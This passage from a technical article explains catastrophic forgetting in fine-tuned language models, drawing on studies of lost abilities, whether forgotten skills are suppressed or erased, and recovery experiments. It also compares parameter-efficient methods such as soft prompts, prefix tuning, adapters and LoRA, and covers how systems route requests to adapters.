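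Kalajdzievski varied only the rank and the number of steps within this method, and the line does not hold for all fine-tuning. He also tried several other methods on OpenOrca, including full fine-tuning and training only the top three layers. Across these, the line explained only 18.5% of the variation, while the formula in P and N explained 87.1%. This was mainly because some methods, including training the top three layers, caused more forgetting than the line predicted, so training fewer weights did not by itself protect against forgetting. Other settings can help, as the lower learning rate and smaller batches did for Joshi and colleagues.

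Kalajdzievski also suggests that larger models forget more because they reach a lower loss on the target task. The BLOOMZ results offer little support for this. The models with 3 and 7.1 billion weights finished with almost the same scores on most of the five tasks (such as 53.27 and 53.30 on dialogue), but the larger one lost more on MMLU. The larger model's higher starting score explains this difference better.

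### What a stable average can hide

A model can lose many correct answers while its average score barely changes, if it gains others. Kalajdzievski trained Llama 2 7B chat on 6,400 OpenOrca examples and tested it on the harder questions in ARC, a set of school science problems. Its accuracy fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but it chose the same option as the base model on just 67.2% of the questions. Some of the changed answers were wrong both times. At most, about 17% of the questions went from right to wrong and about 15% from wrong to right.

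*Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) defines a "lost score", the percentage of a benchmark's questions that the base model answers correctly and the fine-tuned model gets wrong. Across the study's fine-tuned models, the score ranged from 6.1 to 16.0 and averaged 9.5. During reinforcement learning, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights repeatedly switched between right and wrong answers to the same olympiad problems.

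Part of a lost score can come from chance. If a model samples its answers at random and solves each question 70% of the time, two runs of the unchanged model would give a lost score of 21, because the chance of solving a question in the first run and missing it in the second is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Only the amount above this baseline is forgetting. Running the base model twice would measure the baseline.

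Harmon (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counts answers that go from right to wrong as forgetting and answers that go from wrong to right as backward transfer. Counting them separately distinguishes a model that has learned nothing from one that has learned and forgotten equal amounts, which an average score cannot do.

Averages also miss losses in abilities that the usual benchmarks don't test. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) used 28 benchmarks to track how seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families changed with further training on legal or medical data. The benchmarks covered what a model knows, how it behaves by default and how reliably it carries out instructions. After legal training, the 80-billion-weight Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a knowledge test and 0.7% higher on following instructions, but 16.4% lower on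 answering in several languages.

The losses differed greatly between model families. After supervised fine-tuning on legal data, instruction following fell by 13.5% in the Llama models, 2.9% in Gemma and 2.1% in Qwen. Multilingual scores fell by as much as 29.4% in Llama but barely changed in Gemma. These are percentages of the starting score, as in the work of Luo and colleagues, so a 5-point drop is 10% for a model that started at 50 and 6.25% for one that started at 80. Thede and colleagues note that this makes models with high starting scores look more stable.

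CapTrack doesn't measure calibration, which is whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Its closest measures are how often a model hedges and how willing it is to answer. To test willingness, Thede and colleagues cut the end off long prompts, which removed the question. After supervised fine-tuning, the rate at which the Gemma models tried to respond anyway fell by 54.9%, and they refused more often. The researchers count this as drift, but it could be an improvement, since the prompts no longer contained a question to answer.

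Other changes are equally ambiguous. The Gemma models' answers became 39.3% less verbose by CapTrack's measure, which might suit a law firm but not someone who wanted an explanation. Luo and colleagues found that their largest BLOOMZ model's preference for stereotyped sentences fell from 65.82% to 60.61%, which few people would regret. Fine-tuning on ordinary data can also weaken a model's safety behaviour, as Kalajdzievski observed with both of his datasets.

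### When models lose little

The training objective made the largest difference in CapTrack. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the better one relative to the worse one, and compares both probabilities with those from a frozen copy of the starting model. Thede and colleagues compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning, using the same amount of data, mixture of subjects and learning rate. Average scores fell by 2.7% with DPO and 12.7% with supervised fine-tuning. The team suggests that the frozen copy keeps the model close to its starting point.

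DPO's low forgetting sometimes came with less learning. Supervised fine-tuning did better than DPO in all seven models on a medical test of classifying causal claims, but DPO did better in five of the seven on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks.

Fine-tuning on general data instead of legal data didn't reliably help. When Thede and colleagues repeated the experiment with Tulu 3, a broad collection of instructions, some abilities declined less and others declined more. This is consistent with the damage that Li and colleagues found from text simplification. The legal mixture included general instructions and several kinds of legal task, so it was much more varied than a dataset with one kind of answer.

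Thede and colleagues found that every method caused only minor losses in answering questions from a supplied text and in avoiding unsupported claims. Qwen models also kept most of their knowledge and reasoning after supervised fine-tuning, although they lost multilingual ability.

Forgetting also depends on the model's previous training. Luo and colleagues found that earlier instruction tuning can reduce later forgetting, though not in every model. When supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning started from a plain pretrained model, Harmon found low to moderate forgetting and moderate to large gains in mathematics and logic. When the model had already been instruction-tuned, a small amount of further training produced little forgetting and little gain, and training on more data gave mixed results.

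## Is the lost ability erased or only suppressed?

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, describe two ways fine-tuning may make a model fail a task it could do before. It may delete the ability by overwriting the weights the ability depends on, or it may leave the ability in place and learn a small change on top of it, which they call a "wrapper". Format specialisation would be a wrapper if the mT5 model that answered trivia questions with "True" still had the real answers in its weights.

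If fine-tuning only suppressed an ability, a little retraining should restore it, including parts that the retraining data doesn't cover. If fine-tuning erased the ability, retraining should take about as long as teaching it to a similar model that never had it, and should restore only what the new examples teach.

### A theorem prover that stopped calling tools

Goedel-Prover-V2 writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them. Its developers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, a general model with 32 billion weights, on 1.8 million formal-mathematics examples and then applied reinforcement learning on Lean problems.

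Qwen3-32B can call tools, meaning that it can read the description of a function, such as a weather lookup, and write a structured request that a program can run. Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, measured this ability with the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model picks the right function and fills in the right arguments. Qwen3-32B's score on the main set of single requests fell from 89.4% to 4.6% after training on the 1.8 million examples.

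The team wanted to retrain the prover on examples that combine tool calls with correct Lean proofs, but neither model could write them. Qwen3-32B called tools well, but only 0.46% of its proofs passed the Lean checker. The prover wrote good proofs and no longer called tools. So the team divided the work:

1. Qwen3-32B worked on about 250,000 Lean problems with a search tool that finds relevant theorems in Lean's mathematics library.
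2. The team kept the searches and their results but threw away the proofs.
3. The prover read each search record and wrote a new proof, which passed the checker 21% of the time.
4. The team kept only the examples whose proof passed and used at least one theorem from the search.

This produced 18,000 examples. The team selected 100 of them, favouring varied queries, several searches per problem and proofs that used many of the results. They then trained the prover on these 100, going through them 128 times. The table gives scores for the version of the prover without reinforcement learning. ProofNet and MiniF2F are sets of Lean problems, and a problem counts as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeds.

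| Test (%) | Qwen3-32B | Prover | Prover + 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tool requests | 89.4 | 4.6 | 83.8 |
| Making no call when no function fits | 80.0 | 95.8 | 21.7 |
| Tool use over several turns | 63.5 | 0.0 | 17.5 |
| ProofNet | 13.4 | 21.5 | 25.8 |
| MiniF2F | 14.3 | 84.0 | 82.0 |

The 100 examples all involved searching for theorems, yet they restored most of the model's ability to call functions for weather, databases and file systems. They also raised the number of ProofNet problems it solved from 40 to 48 out of 186. The search tool accounts for much of that gain, because 36 of the 48 proofs used a theorem the prover had never written in any of its attempts without the tool. On MiniF2F, the retrained model solved five fewer problems out of 244.

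The recovery was far from complete. The retrained model called a function in most cases where none was suitable, probably because every training example contained a tool call. The prover scored 95.8% on this test only because it hardly ever called anything. Tool use over several turns stayed far below the base model's level, at 27.5% with 1,000 training examples and 9.5% with all 18,000.

Chung and colleagues had first tried merging, which blends the weights of two models into one. They mixed the prover with Qwen3-32B in steps of 10% and gave each mixture Lean problems and the search tool. As the share of Qwen3-32B rose, the mixtures made working tool calls on more problems but solved fewer of them. No mixture did both well, whereas the prover did after the 100 examples. But the merging experiment gives little evidence about whether the prover had kept the ability, since each mixture contains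 some of the base model's weights.

Chung and colleagues conclude that the mathematics training suppressed tool use without destroying it. One of their reasons is that more examples did not raise the score on single requests, which was 83.5% with 1,000 examples and 80.2% with 18,000. They argue that more data should have raised the score if the model were learning a new skill. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because they repeated the smaller sets many more times to keep the total amount of training roughly equal.

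### Forgotten facts that came back

It is hard to tell whether a model has recovered a skill or learned it again, because a capable model can pick up a skill from a few examples. Arbitrary facts make a cleaner test. A model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's, so if it gives the right date after training only on other people's birthdays, it must have had the date already.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, built a test on this principle. They trained a model from scratch on statements about 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes, such as a birthday, a university and an employer. Task 0 was to answer questions about these people, so the model had to learn how to answer but no new facts. Task 1 was to answer questions about another 20,000 invented people, whose facts the model also had to learn.

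After training on Task 0, the model answered nearly all of the Task 0 questions correctly. Within the first 150 of the 62,500 training steps on Task 1, its accuracy on them fell to about 10%. Zheng and colleagues copied the model at various points in training, trained each copy on half of the Task 0 questions for a single pass and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps scored almost 100%, and a copy from the end of Task 1 still scored 96%. The model had kept almost all the facts and had only stopped giving them as answers. The researchers call this spurious forgetting and describe performance as the sum of underlying knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular task.

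They propose that training on Task 1 adds to the network's internal signals without overwriting the old ones. If a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, and training adds ΔW, the output changes from Wx to Wx + ΔWx. When WᵀΔW = 0, the added part is at right angles to the old output, since (Wx)·(ΔWx) = xᵀWᵀΔWx = 0. For example, an old output of (3, 0) might become (3, 4). The 3 is still there, but the next layer receives a different signal and may respond wrongly. The proof covers a simplified network of linear layers. In the trained model, the team found that the later steps of Task 1 changed the lowest layers, including the one that represents input words, in directions nearly at right angles to earlier changes.

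If changes in the lowest layers cause the loss, freezing those layers should reduce it. The team repeated Task 1 with the lower layers frozen:

| Training on Task 1 | Accuracy on Task 0 (%) | Accuracy on Task 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All layers trained | 11.2 | 99.9 |
| Lowest 8 layers frozen | 39.7 | 99.9 |
| Lowest 7 layers frozen, stopped early | 44.2 | 99.9 |
| All layers trained, 20% of Task 0 data mixed in | 76.9 | 99.9 |

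Freezing the layers quadrupled the accuracy on Task 0 without reducing what the model learned on Task 1, so at least some of the damage was not necessary for learning the new facts. The recovery test shows that the old facts survived in the fully trained model. The freezing result alone doesn't show this, because frozen layers cannot lose anything. Freezing also solved less than half of the problem, since the frozen model gave 44% of the answers and 96% were recoverable.

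Zheng and colleagues found similar behaviour when they trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model on eight real tasks in turn, including question answering, code completion and mathematics. Accuracy on an earlier task sometimes dropped to zero and then rose again while the model trained on other tasks. The average score at the end was 47.4 with all layers trained and 53.2 with the lowest three frozen. But when the tasks were to memorise new facts, freezing three layers from the start lowered the score from 62.5 to 53.8, while freezing one layer after the first task raised it to 70.9.

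The errors may also be mainly in how an answer begins, since a wrong opening can make the rest wrong. According to *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025), if what a model learned for an old task holds only for the first five tokens or fewer, retraining just the output layer on 50 to 100 examples can restore the ability.

### What hides the facts and what reveals them

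In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) describe forgetting that reverses itself without any old data. They trained a small transformer on two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. For each attribute, such as hometown, they drew A's answers from one half of the possible answers and B's from the other half. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people, whose answers all came from B's half.

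The model's recall of the facts about B was mostly intact. Its recall of the facts about A collapsed almost at once, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then declined slowly. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of both groups declined slowly and steadily, without a collapse.

The team explained this with a two-layer network that maps questions to answers. Each question i is a vector

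kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

where μ is the part that all questions share (such as the wording "The hometown of ... is"), eᵢ is the part specific to one person, and α sets how much the questions have in common. The first layer turns kᵢ into an internal state hᵢ, from which the second layer reads the answer. Let δ_b be the gradient of the loss on new fact b with respect to its own internal state. Training on n new facts then moves the state of an old fact a at the rate

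dh_a/dt = −(1/n) Σ_b (k_b · k_a) δ_b ≈ −α δ̄

where δ̄ is the average of the δ_b. The approximation holds because the specific parts of two questions are nearly at right angles, which leaves k_b · k_a ≈ α. The result does not depend on a, so every old fact moves in the same direction at the same speed.

The shared movement is large when the new answers all come from one half of the list, because every new fact then pushes the model towards that half. Suppose the right answer to a question about A scores 8, the other answers in its half score at most 6, and the best answer in B's half scores 5. If the shared movement adds 4 to every answer in B's half, the best of them scores 9 and the model gets the question wrong. But the right answer still has the highest score in its own half, and the model will give it again once the shared movement goes away.

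The shift goes away because of normalisation, a step in every transformer that rescales internal states to a fixed length. Suppose the part of a state that identifies one fact has length 1, and a shared shift of length 3 is added at right angles to it. The total length is √10, or about 3.16, so rescaling the state to length 1 shrinks the identifying part to about 0.32. Early in fine-tuning, this shrinking lowers the loss because the identifying parts of the new facts still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new facts, those parts point to the right answers, so shrinking them raises the loss and training reverses the shift, which also brings back the old facts. When the team removed normalisation, the old facts never recovered.

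Each fact's internal state also drifts a little in its own direction. These small changes accumulate, and training doesn't reverse them, which causes the slow decline at the end. To check this explanation, the team went back to the transformer and subtracted the average change in the answer scores for the facts about A. This removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

The team then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained model with a billion weights, and tracked 422 facts that it already knew. When the new facts were about invented people with randomly chosen employers, cities, countries and languages, recall of the old facts collapsed, recovered and then slowly declined, as in the small model. Recall did not recover during training when the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers. A product's type is a clue to its maker, since a car usually comes from a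 carmaker. Palit and colleagues argue that the shared shift therefore stays useful for the new facts, so training never removes it.

Even in that run, most of the lost facts were still in the model. The change that fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix is a sum of simpler matrices, each acting along a single direction. When the team removed the largest of these from the change in every weight matrix, recall of the old facts largely returned, whichever set of new facts the model was trained on. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also reduced recall of the new facts, but it did more than reverse part of the fine-tuning. Once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited version had when it was equally accurate on the new ones. These results come from one pretrained model, and the two sets of new facts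 differ in more than how predictable the answers are.

### How much does a quick recovery prove?

Quick recovery during retraining shows that something useful survived. What survived may be less than the whole ability, because a model can also relearn a skill quickly by drawing on other abilities. The best check is to give the same retraining to a control model that never had the ability.

Jain and colleagues tested whether small models that write children's stories relearn a lost ability faster than a control learns it for the first time. They pretrained models to include features such as a plot twist, fine-tuned them to stop writing twists, and then trained them to write twists again. Before this last stage, the control had never seen a story with a twist, and both it and the models from one of the fine-tuning methods put a twist in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps, the fine-tuned models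 were at 44% and 56% (for two learning rates) and the control was at 31%. After 3,000 steps, the fine-tuned models were at 81% and 75%, and the control was at 81%. The advantage was short-lived, so a test run only at the end of retraining would miss it. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests very small samples of stories. The training loss is firmer evidence. In the fine-tuned models, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that models without the earlier ability never reached.

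In a second experiment, models learned to count one letter in a string and were then fine-tuned to count another. Removing 5 to 15 neurons often restored the original ability. Retraining restored it in 100 to 1,000 steps if the model had practiced counting the second letter a lot during pretraining, and in about 3,000 if it had practiced very little. A model that had never learned to count the first letter needed 4,500, so in the slowest case the surviving ability saved only about a third of the steps.

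Chung and colleagues ran no such control for Goedel-Prover-V2. A model of similar size that had never learned to call tools might also have reached a high score after 128 passes through 100 well-chosen examples. The tool calls in those examples came from Qwen3-32B, so the prover was learning from its own base model's output. The team stresses that the training calls used XML, while the benchmark used JSON. But each training call was a JSON object between XML tags, so the formats differed little. The poor results on longer tasks could mean that the prover had partly lost the ability, or that examples of theorem search were the wrong ones to restore it. Suppression is still the likelier explanation for single requests, given how far the ability spread beyond theorem search, but the experiment doesn't rule out relearning.

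Repairs that don't retrain the model on its lost tasks have a different weakness as evidence. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) subtracted the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, split each matrix of changes into single directions, and added only the few largest back to the base weights. Across 14 fine-tuned models and nine benchmarks, fine-tuning had lowered 30 of the 126 scores by at least 3 points. The edit reversed 81% of that damage on average and kept 97% of the accuracy on the target tasks. Rescaling single directions can also undo forgetting caused by LoRA. The edit's success shows that much of the damage can be separated from the new skill, but not that the fine-tuned model alone had kept the old abilities, because the edit uses the base model's weights.

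The edit is also nearly the reverse of the one by Palit and colleagues, who removed the largest direction and kept the rest. Both edits may be right for their own setting, since the two teams studied different models and different losses (benchmark scores in one study, recall of single facts in the other). But the contrast does mean that the size of a direction is not a general guide to whether it does harm.

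In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) froze the fine-tuned model and attached a small network that reads its internal states and corrects its output on general questions. The repair itself used no base weights, but a second network generated the small network's weights in a single step by comparing the internal states of the fine-tuned and base models. The repaired models reached 93.4% of the base models' average score on 15 general benchmarks. The small network has about 10 million weights, 0.13% as many as the main model, so it can hardly contain all those abilities itself. But the researchers had trained the second network on labelled examples of general tasks, using models fine-tuned for other purposes, and some of the recovered score may come from that training.

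### Evidence of real erasure

An ability may survive even when attempts to recover it fail, since another prompt or set of examples might have worked. Evidence of erasure would be stronger if the model relearned the ability no faster than a control that never had it, or if retraining it on some of a set of unrelated lost facts did not improve its recall of the others. It would also help if a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal states, could no longer detect the information.

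*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports something close to the second result. The researchers trained a model to remove facts on five topics, then retrained it on two of the topics and tested it on the other three. It answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 steps of retraining and 9 of 60 after 1,000. In the similar test by Zheng and colleagues, the model scored 96% on questions left out of the retraining. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, the training in *Unlearning That Lasts* was designed to remove the facts.

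Even deliberate removal often fails to erase what a model has learned. In the main experiments of *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), retraining on 10% of the removed data restored performance. Forgetting appeared irreversible only when a method that targets influential weights was followed by retraining on unrelated data or on half of the data the model was meant to keep. This is weaker evidence of erasure, because none of that retraining data covered the lost material.

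Ordinary training can also overwrite knowledge when a model has no room left. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million weights on 100 billion tokens of text, about 17,000 tokens per weight, and then fine-tuned it on Spanish. To stand in for the old training data, they used text the model had generated itself, and they penalized any change in its predictions on that text. With a weak penalty, the model learned Spanish but its English got worse, and with a strong one, it kept its English but didn't reach the target loss on Spanish. A model pretrained on only 20 tokens per weight could improve its Spanish without losing English.

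Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per weight. A model with 6 million weights could therefore store 1.5 to 3 megabytes, and once it has filled this space, it must discard something to learn more. Developers often train small models for much longer than is efficient because they are cheaper to run, and have trained some on up to 60,000 tokens per weight. Those models are the most likely to lose knowledge permanently. The experiment doesn't measure how quickly the model could relearn its lost English, but suppression doesn't easily explain why it couldn't do well on both languages at once.

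The evidence from probes is more mixed and comes mostly from image classifiers. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) reports that pretrained networks lose almost none of the internal features that separate the old classes, even with very little replay, and that most of the forgetting happens in the final classifying layer. *Lost or Hidden?* (Filus, Corizzo and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual visual patterns inside a small image network as it learned one task after another. A simple linear correction of the network's internal states recovered many patterns that seemed to have vanished, but in a sequence of ten tasks it recovered fewer as more tasks went by. The correction has to learn from the old task's data, so it can show that the information is still there, but the network may not be able to use it unaided.

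## How can a model be specialised while its weights stay frozen?

A developer can specialise a frozen model by adding material in its input, inside its layers or alongside its weight matrices. These methods differ greatly in how many numbers they train. Llama 2 7B is a convenient example for counting these numbers. It has about 7 billion weights and 32 layers, and it represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers.

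### Instructions and examples in the input

The simplest method is prompting, which requires no training. To classify film reviews, a user can put the question "Is the following movie review positive or negative?" before each one, perhaps with a few labelled reviews as examples.

A model's input can hold only a limited number of examples. Lester and Constant (2022), in *Guiding Frozen Language Models with Learned Soft Prompts*, put the usual limit at under 50, whereas a training set may contain millions. Current models accept much longer inputs, but the examples still take up space in every request.

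Good wording for a prompt is also hard to find. In early tests for *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021), plain instructions to summarise a table failed with GPT-2 and BART, two fairly small models, but worked with GPT-3. Training can't easily improve the wording, because gradient steps make small changes and a word can only be replaced with another word, not adjusted slightly.

### Soft prompts and prefixes

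A soft prompt gets round this problem, because its vectors don't have to match any word. A language model starts by looking up a vector for each token in its input, and the soft prompt goes in front of those. Training it takes four steps:

1. The developer chooses a length, such as 100 vectors, and sets the starting values, often by copying the vectors of common words or of the task's answer labels.
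2. The frozen model processes the soft prompt followed by a training example.
3. The training program computes the loss on the correct answer and its gradient for each number in the soft prompt.
4. It changes only those numbers, then repeats the process with other examples.

The number of trained values is the number of vectors times the width of each, so 100 vectors with a width of 4,096 contain 409,600 values. Lester and colleagues found that using more than 20 vectors brought little further gain, and that their largest T5 model did well with only one. The trained vectors are hard to interpret. The real words nearest to them often include the answer labels that the developer started from, but the rest make little sense.

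A soft prompt has to work with the frozen weights' existing behaviour, including unwanted behaviour from pretraining. T5 was pretrained to fill gaps in text, and every answer began with a special marker. Full fine-tuning easily removes this behaviour, but a soft prompt may not. With soft prompts on the original T5, the mid-sized models never learned to give a valid label on many tasks and scored 0% on them. Lester and colleagues therefore continued T5's pretraining on ordinary text for another 100,000 steps, a tenth of the original number, then froze the new weights and used them for every task.

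Li and Liang's prefix tuning trains vectors in every layer of a transformer. In each layer, every position in the text has two stored vectors, a key and a value. The model compares each later position with the keys and reads from the values whose keys match best. Prefix tuning adds a few invented positions at the start of the text and trains the keys and values of those positions directly. With a soft prompt, the frozen model computes the keys and values from trained input vectors, so the developer has less control over them. A prefix of 10 positions in Llama 2 7B would have 10 positions × 32 layers × 2 vectors × 4,096 numbers per vector = 2,621,440 trained numbers.

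Training these numbers directly proved unstable, so Li and Liang used a large extra network to generate them from a smaller matrix. They trained both and kept only the finished prefix. For describing tables in English, the prefix contained about 250,000 numbers, or 0.1% of the size of the GPT-2 model they used.

### Bottleneck adapters

Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, put small trained layers inside the network. Each adapter takes a vector h of width d, compresses it to a much smaller width m, applies a simple nonlinear function σ, expands the result back to width d and adds it to h:

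adapter(h) = h + U σ(D h)

Here D is an m × d matrix and U is a d × m matrix. Training starts with both close to zero, so the adapter at first passes h on almost unchanged and the model behaves like the base model. Including the constants added at each step, an adapter has 2md + d + m trained numbers, or 528,448 if d is 4,096 and m is 64. Houlsby and colleagues use two adapters per layer, so a 32-layer model would need about 33.8 million trained numbers.

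They also train a new copy of the model's normalisation weights for each task. These copies replace weights in the original network, so a developer who removes the adapters must also restore the originals.

Adapters slow the model down because it has to run the extra layers one after another. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) measured the delay in a medium-sized GPT-2 model. It was 21% to 30% when the model processed one short input at a time, and 2% to 3% when it processed 32 longer inputs together.

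### LoRA

LoRA puts the trained part beside a weight matrix instead of after it. For a frozen matrix W that turns an input of width k into an output of width d, the adapted matrix is

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

where r is the rank, A is an r × k matrix, B is a d × r matrix and α is a constant. For an input x, the output becomes Wx + (α/r)B(Ax). Multiplying by A reduces the input to r numbers, and each column of B is a direction in which one of those numbers pushes the output. At rank 1, LoRA can push the output only along a single line, whatever the input is. Hu and colleagues expected this to be enough at low ranks because they suspected that adapting a model to a task changes its weights in only a few independent directions.

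Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. The product BA is then zero, so the adapted model starts out identical to the base model. Dividing by r keeps the early changes about the same size at every rank. As a result, the best learning rate hardly depends on rank, according to *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a report by the AI company Thinking Machines.

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 16, A and B each have 65,536 numbers. LoRA therefore trains 131,072 numbers, against 16,777,216 in the full matrix, or 0.78%. Rank 16 is a typical choice. It is the median among 7,051 public adapters that Kliukovkin (2026) counted for *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*

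The number of trained values also depends on how many matrices get an adapter. Hu and colleagues adapted only matrices in the attention part of each layer, which reads from other positions. Thinking Machines found that adapting the feed-forward part, which holds most of the weights, worked better than adapting attention, even with the same number of trained values. Applied to all the layers of Llama 3.1 8B at rank 256, LoRA trains 0.70 billion values, nearly 9% of the model. As the rank rises, LoRA approaches full fine-tuning, and at rank 2,048 the two thin matrices have as many values as the square matrix they modify.

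These are the totals for typical settings on a model with the shape of Llama 2 7B:

| Method | Setting | Trained numbers | Share of 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | any length | 0 | 0% |
| Soft prompt | 100 vectors | 409,600 | 0.006% |
| Prefix tuning | 10 positions in every layer | 2,621,440 | 0.04% |
| LoRA | rank 16, two matrices per layer | 8,388,608 | 0.12% |
| Bottleneck adapters | width 64, two per layer | 33,820,672 | 0.48% |
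| Full fine-tuning | every weight | about 7 billion | 100% |

### What freezing guarantees

Removing the module restores the base model exactly, and training a module for one task can't damage the modules for other tasks. With frozen weights θ and a module φ_A trained on task A, the model computes f(x; θ, φ_A) for an input x. Training a second module, φ_B, on task B changes only φ_B, so f(x; θ, φ_A) stays the same for every input.

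Houlsby and colleagues say that a model with frozen weights and a separate module for each task has "perfect memory of previous tasks". That is a stronger claim than any forgetting score can support, because a score covers only the abilities that somebody tested. If Luo and colleagues had trained a separate module for each of their five writing tasks, the fifth could not have damaged the first four. Separate modules are also useful for privacy. Li and Liang suggest giving each user a personal prefix, trained only on that user's data.

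The guarantee holds only while every task has its own module. If a developer trains the same LoRA first on accounting and then on law, it may lose some of its accounting skill. The guarantee also depends on keeping the same base model, since a module trained for one set of weights may not work with another.

### What happens while the module is attached

The guarantee doesn't cover the combined system. A model with a LoRA attached computes exactly what a fine-tuned model with weights W′ would. If training on true-or-false questions has made the LoRA favour the words "True" and "False", the combined model can answer a trivia question with "True", as the fine-tuned mT5 did. A small module can also have a large effect, since a soft prompt of five vectors is enough to steer the largest T5 model.

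Attaching modules can lower a model's score on tasks the modules weren't trained on. In *LoRAWeaver*, D Souza, Jackson and colleagues (2026) tested seven methods for choosing which of 48 LoRA adapters to attach to Llama 2 for a given question. Each adapter had been trained on one language task, and none had been trained on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles. On those puzzles, the 7-billion-weight model scored 39.3 with nothing attached, and five of the seven methods lowered its score, the worst to 36.2. The 13-billion-weight model scored 41.1 with nothing attached, and two of the methods lowered its score, the worse one to 35.2.

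The adapters helped on other unseen tasks. All seven methods raised the 7-billion-weight model's MMLU score, from 30.2 without an adapter to between 42.3 and 49.3. The model also scored zero on two sets of mathematics problems without an adapter, while the adapted versions got a few percent right. A score of exactly zero suggests that the model wasn't giving its answers in the form the test required, and training on any task with short answers may have fixed that. Later studies have found that how much a model forgets with a LoRA attached varies with rank and training settings.

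Merging a LoRA also gives up the guarantee. A developer can compute W′ once and store it in place of W, which removes the extra calculation and any delay it causes, but the adapter is then always on. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting (α/r)BA recovers W, apart from small rounding errors, so a developer who has a copy of the adapter can undo the merge. Someone who downloads only the merged model cannot recover W this way, so for them it is a fine-tuned model.

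### Which module for which request?

A system benefits from the guarantee only if it attaches the right module to each request, and none when none fits. The simplest solution is to let the application choose. With vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, the application puts the adapter's name in the request field that would otherwise hold the model's name. This works well if the accounting firm has a separate button for accounting questions.

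When people type all their requests into one box, the system needs a router, a component that chooses modules from the text of the request. In the invented accounting example, the module scored 74 on accounting, against 40 for the base model, and 53 on other tasks, against 60. If the router makes the wrong choice for 10% of requests of each kind, and the mistakes are unrelated to difficulty, the system scores 0.9 × 74 + 0.1 × 40 = 70.6 on accounting and 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 53 = 59.3 on the rest. Here, leaving the module off an accounting request does much more harm than attaching it to another kind of request.

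Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues (*Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations*, 2026) count over 2,300 public adapters for Llama 2 7B alone. Often there is no training data to show what an adapter is for. Their router, LoRAuter, starts with a list of known tasks and up to 200 test examples of each. It tries the adapters on those examples and records the best one for each task. When a request arrives, a separate model turns the text into a vector, and the router finds the three tasks with the most similar vectors. It adds up the outputs of their adapters, giving more weight to the closer tasks.

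On 48 tasks, LoRAuter reached 101.2% of the correct adapter's score with the 7-billion-weight model and 98.8% with the 13-billion-weight one. When the researchers removed the correct adapter, a single adapter from another task reached about 80% of its score, and a mixture of three reached 88.4% with the smaller model and 86.8% with the larger. When they used 1,567 public adapters instead of their own 48, the smaller model's result for tasks without a matching adapter fell only to 85.7%.

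LoRAWeaver instead passes each request through every adapter. In each part of the network, it picks the adapters that push the model's internal state in the same direction as they do on their own training examples. Its average score with the smaller model was 50.2, compared with 58.2 for always using the correct adapter. With the larger model, the figures were 56.9 and 62.7. D Souza and colleagues average the scores differently from Dhasade and colleagues, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Checking 48 adapters takes LoRAWeaver about 0.29 seconds, and at that rate checking 2,300 would take nearly 14 seconds.

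Both routers always attach the few adapters that match best, even when the match is poor. A general request therefore never reaches the base model alone, although freezing the weights protects that model's abilities. *Adaptive Minds* (2025) describes a system in which the base model reads a description of each adapter and calls one as a tool when it seems useful. The model can answer without an adapter or use several in turn. Using several would suit a request to check a set of accounts and then summarise the problems, provided the base model can recognise when an adapter would help.

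Routing also brings back a weak form of interference between tasks. Training a law module can't change the accounting module, but once the law module is in the pool, the router might send it some accounting questions. The developer therefore has to test old tasks again after adding a module, even though none of the old weights have changed.

### Many modules on one server

A merged LoRA adapter adds no computation when the model runs, but each merged copy of the model serves only one adapter. Hu and colleagues calculate that 100 merged versions of GPT-3 would take about 35 terabytes. One copy with 100 rank-4 adapters would need about 354 gigabytes, since each adapter takes 35 megabytes.

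Keeping the adapters separate makes it harder to batch requests. Servers are fast because they process many requests at once, and every request in a batch normally uses the same weights. Soft prompts and prefixes are easy to batch because each request includes its own extra vectors. In 2021, Li and Liang thought that no other method of this kind could mix tasks in one batch.

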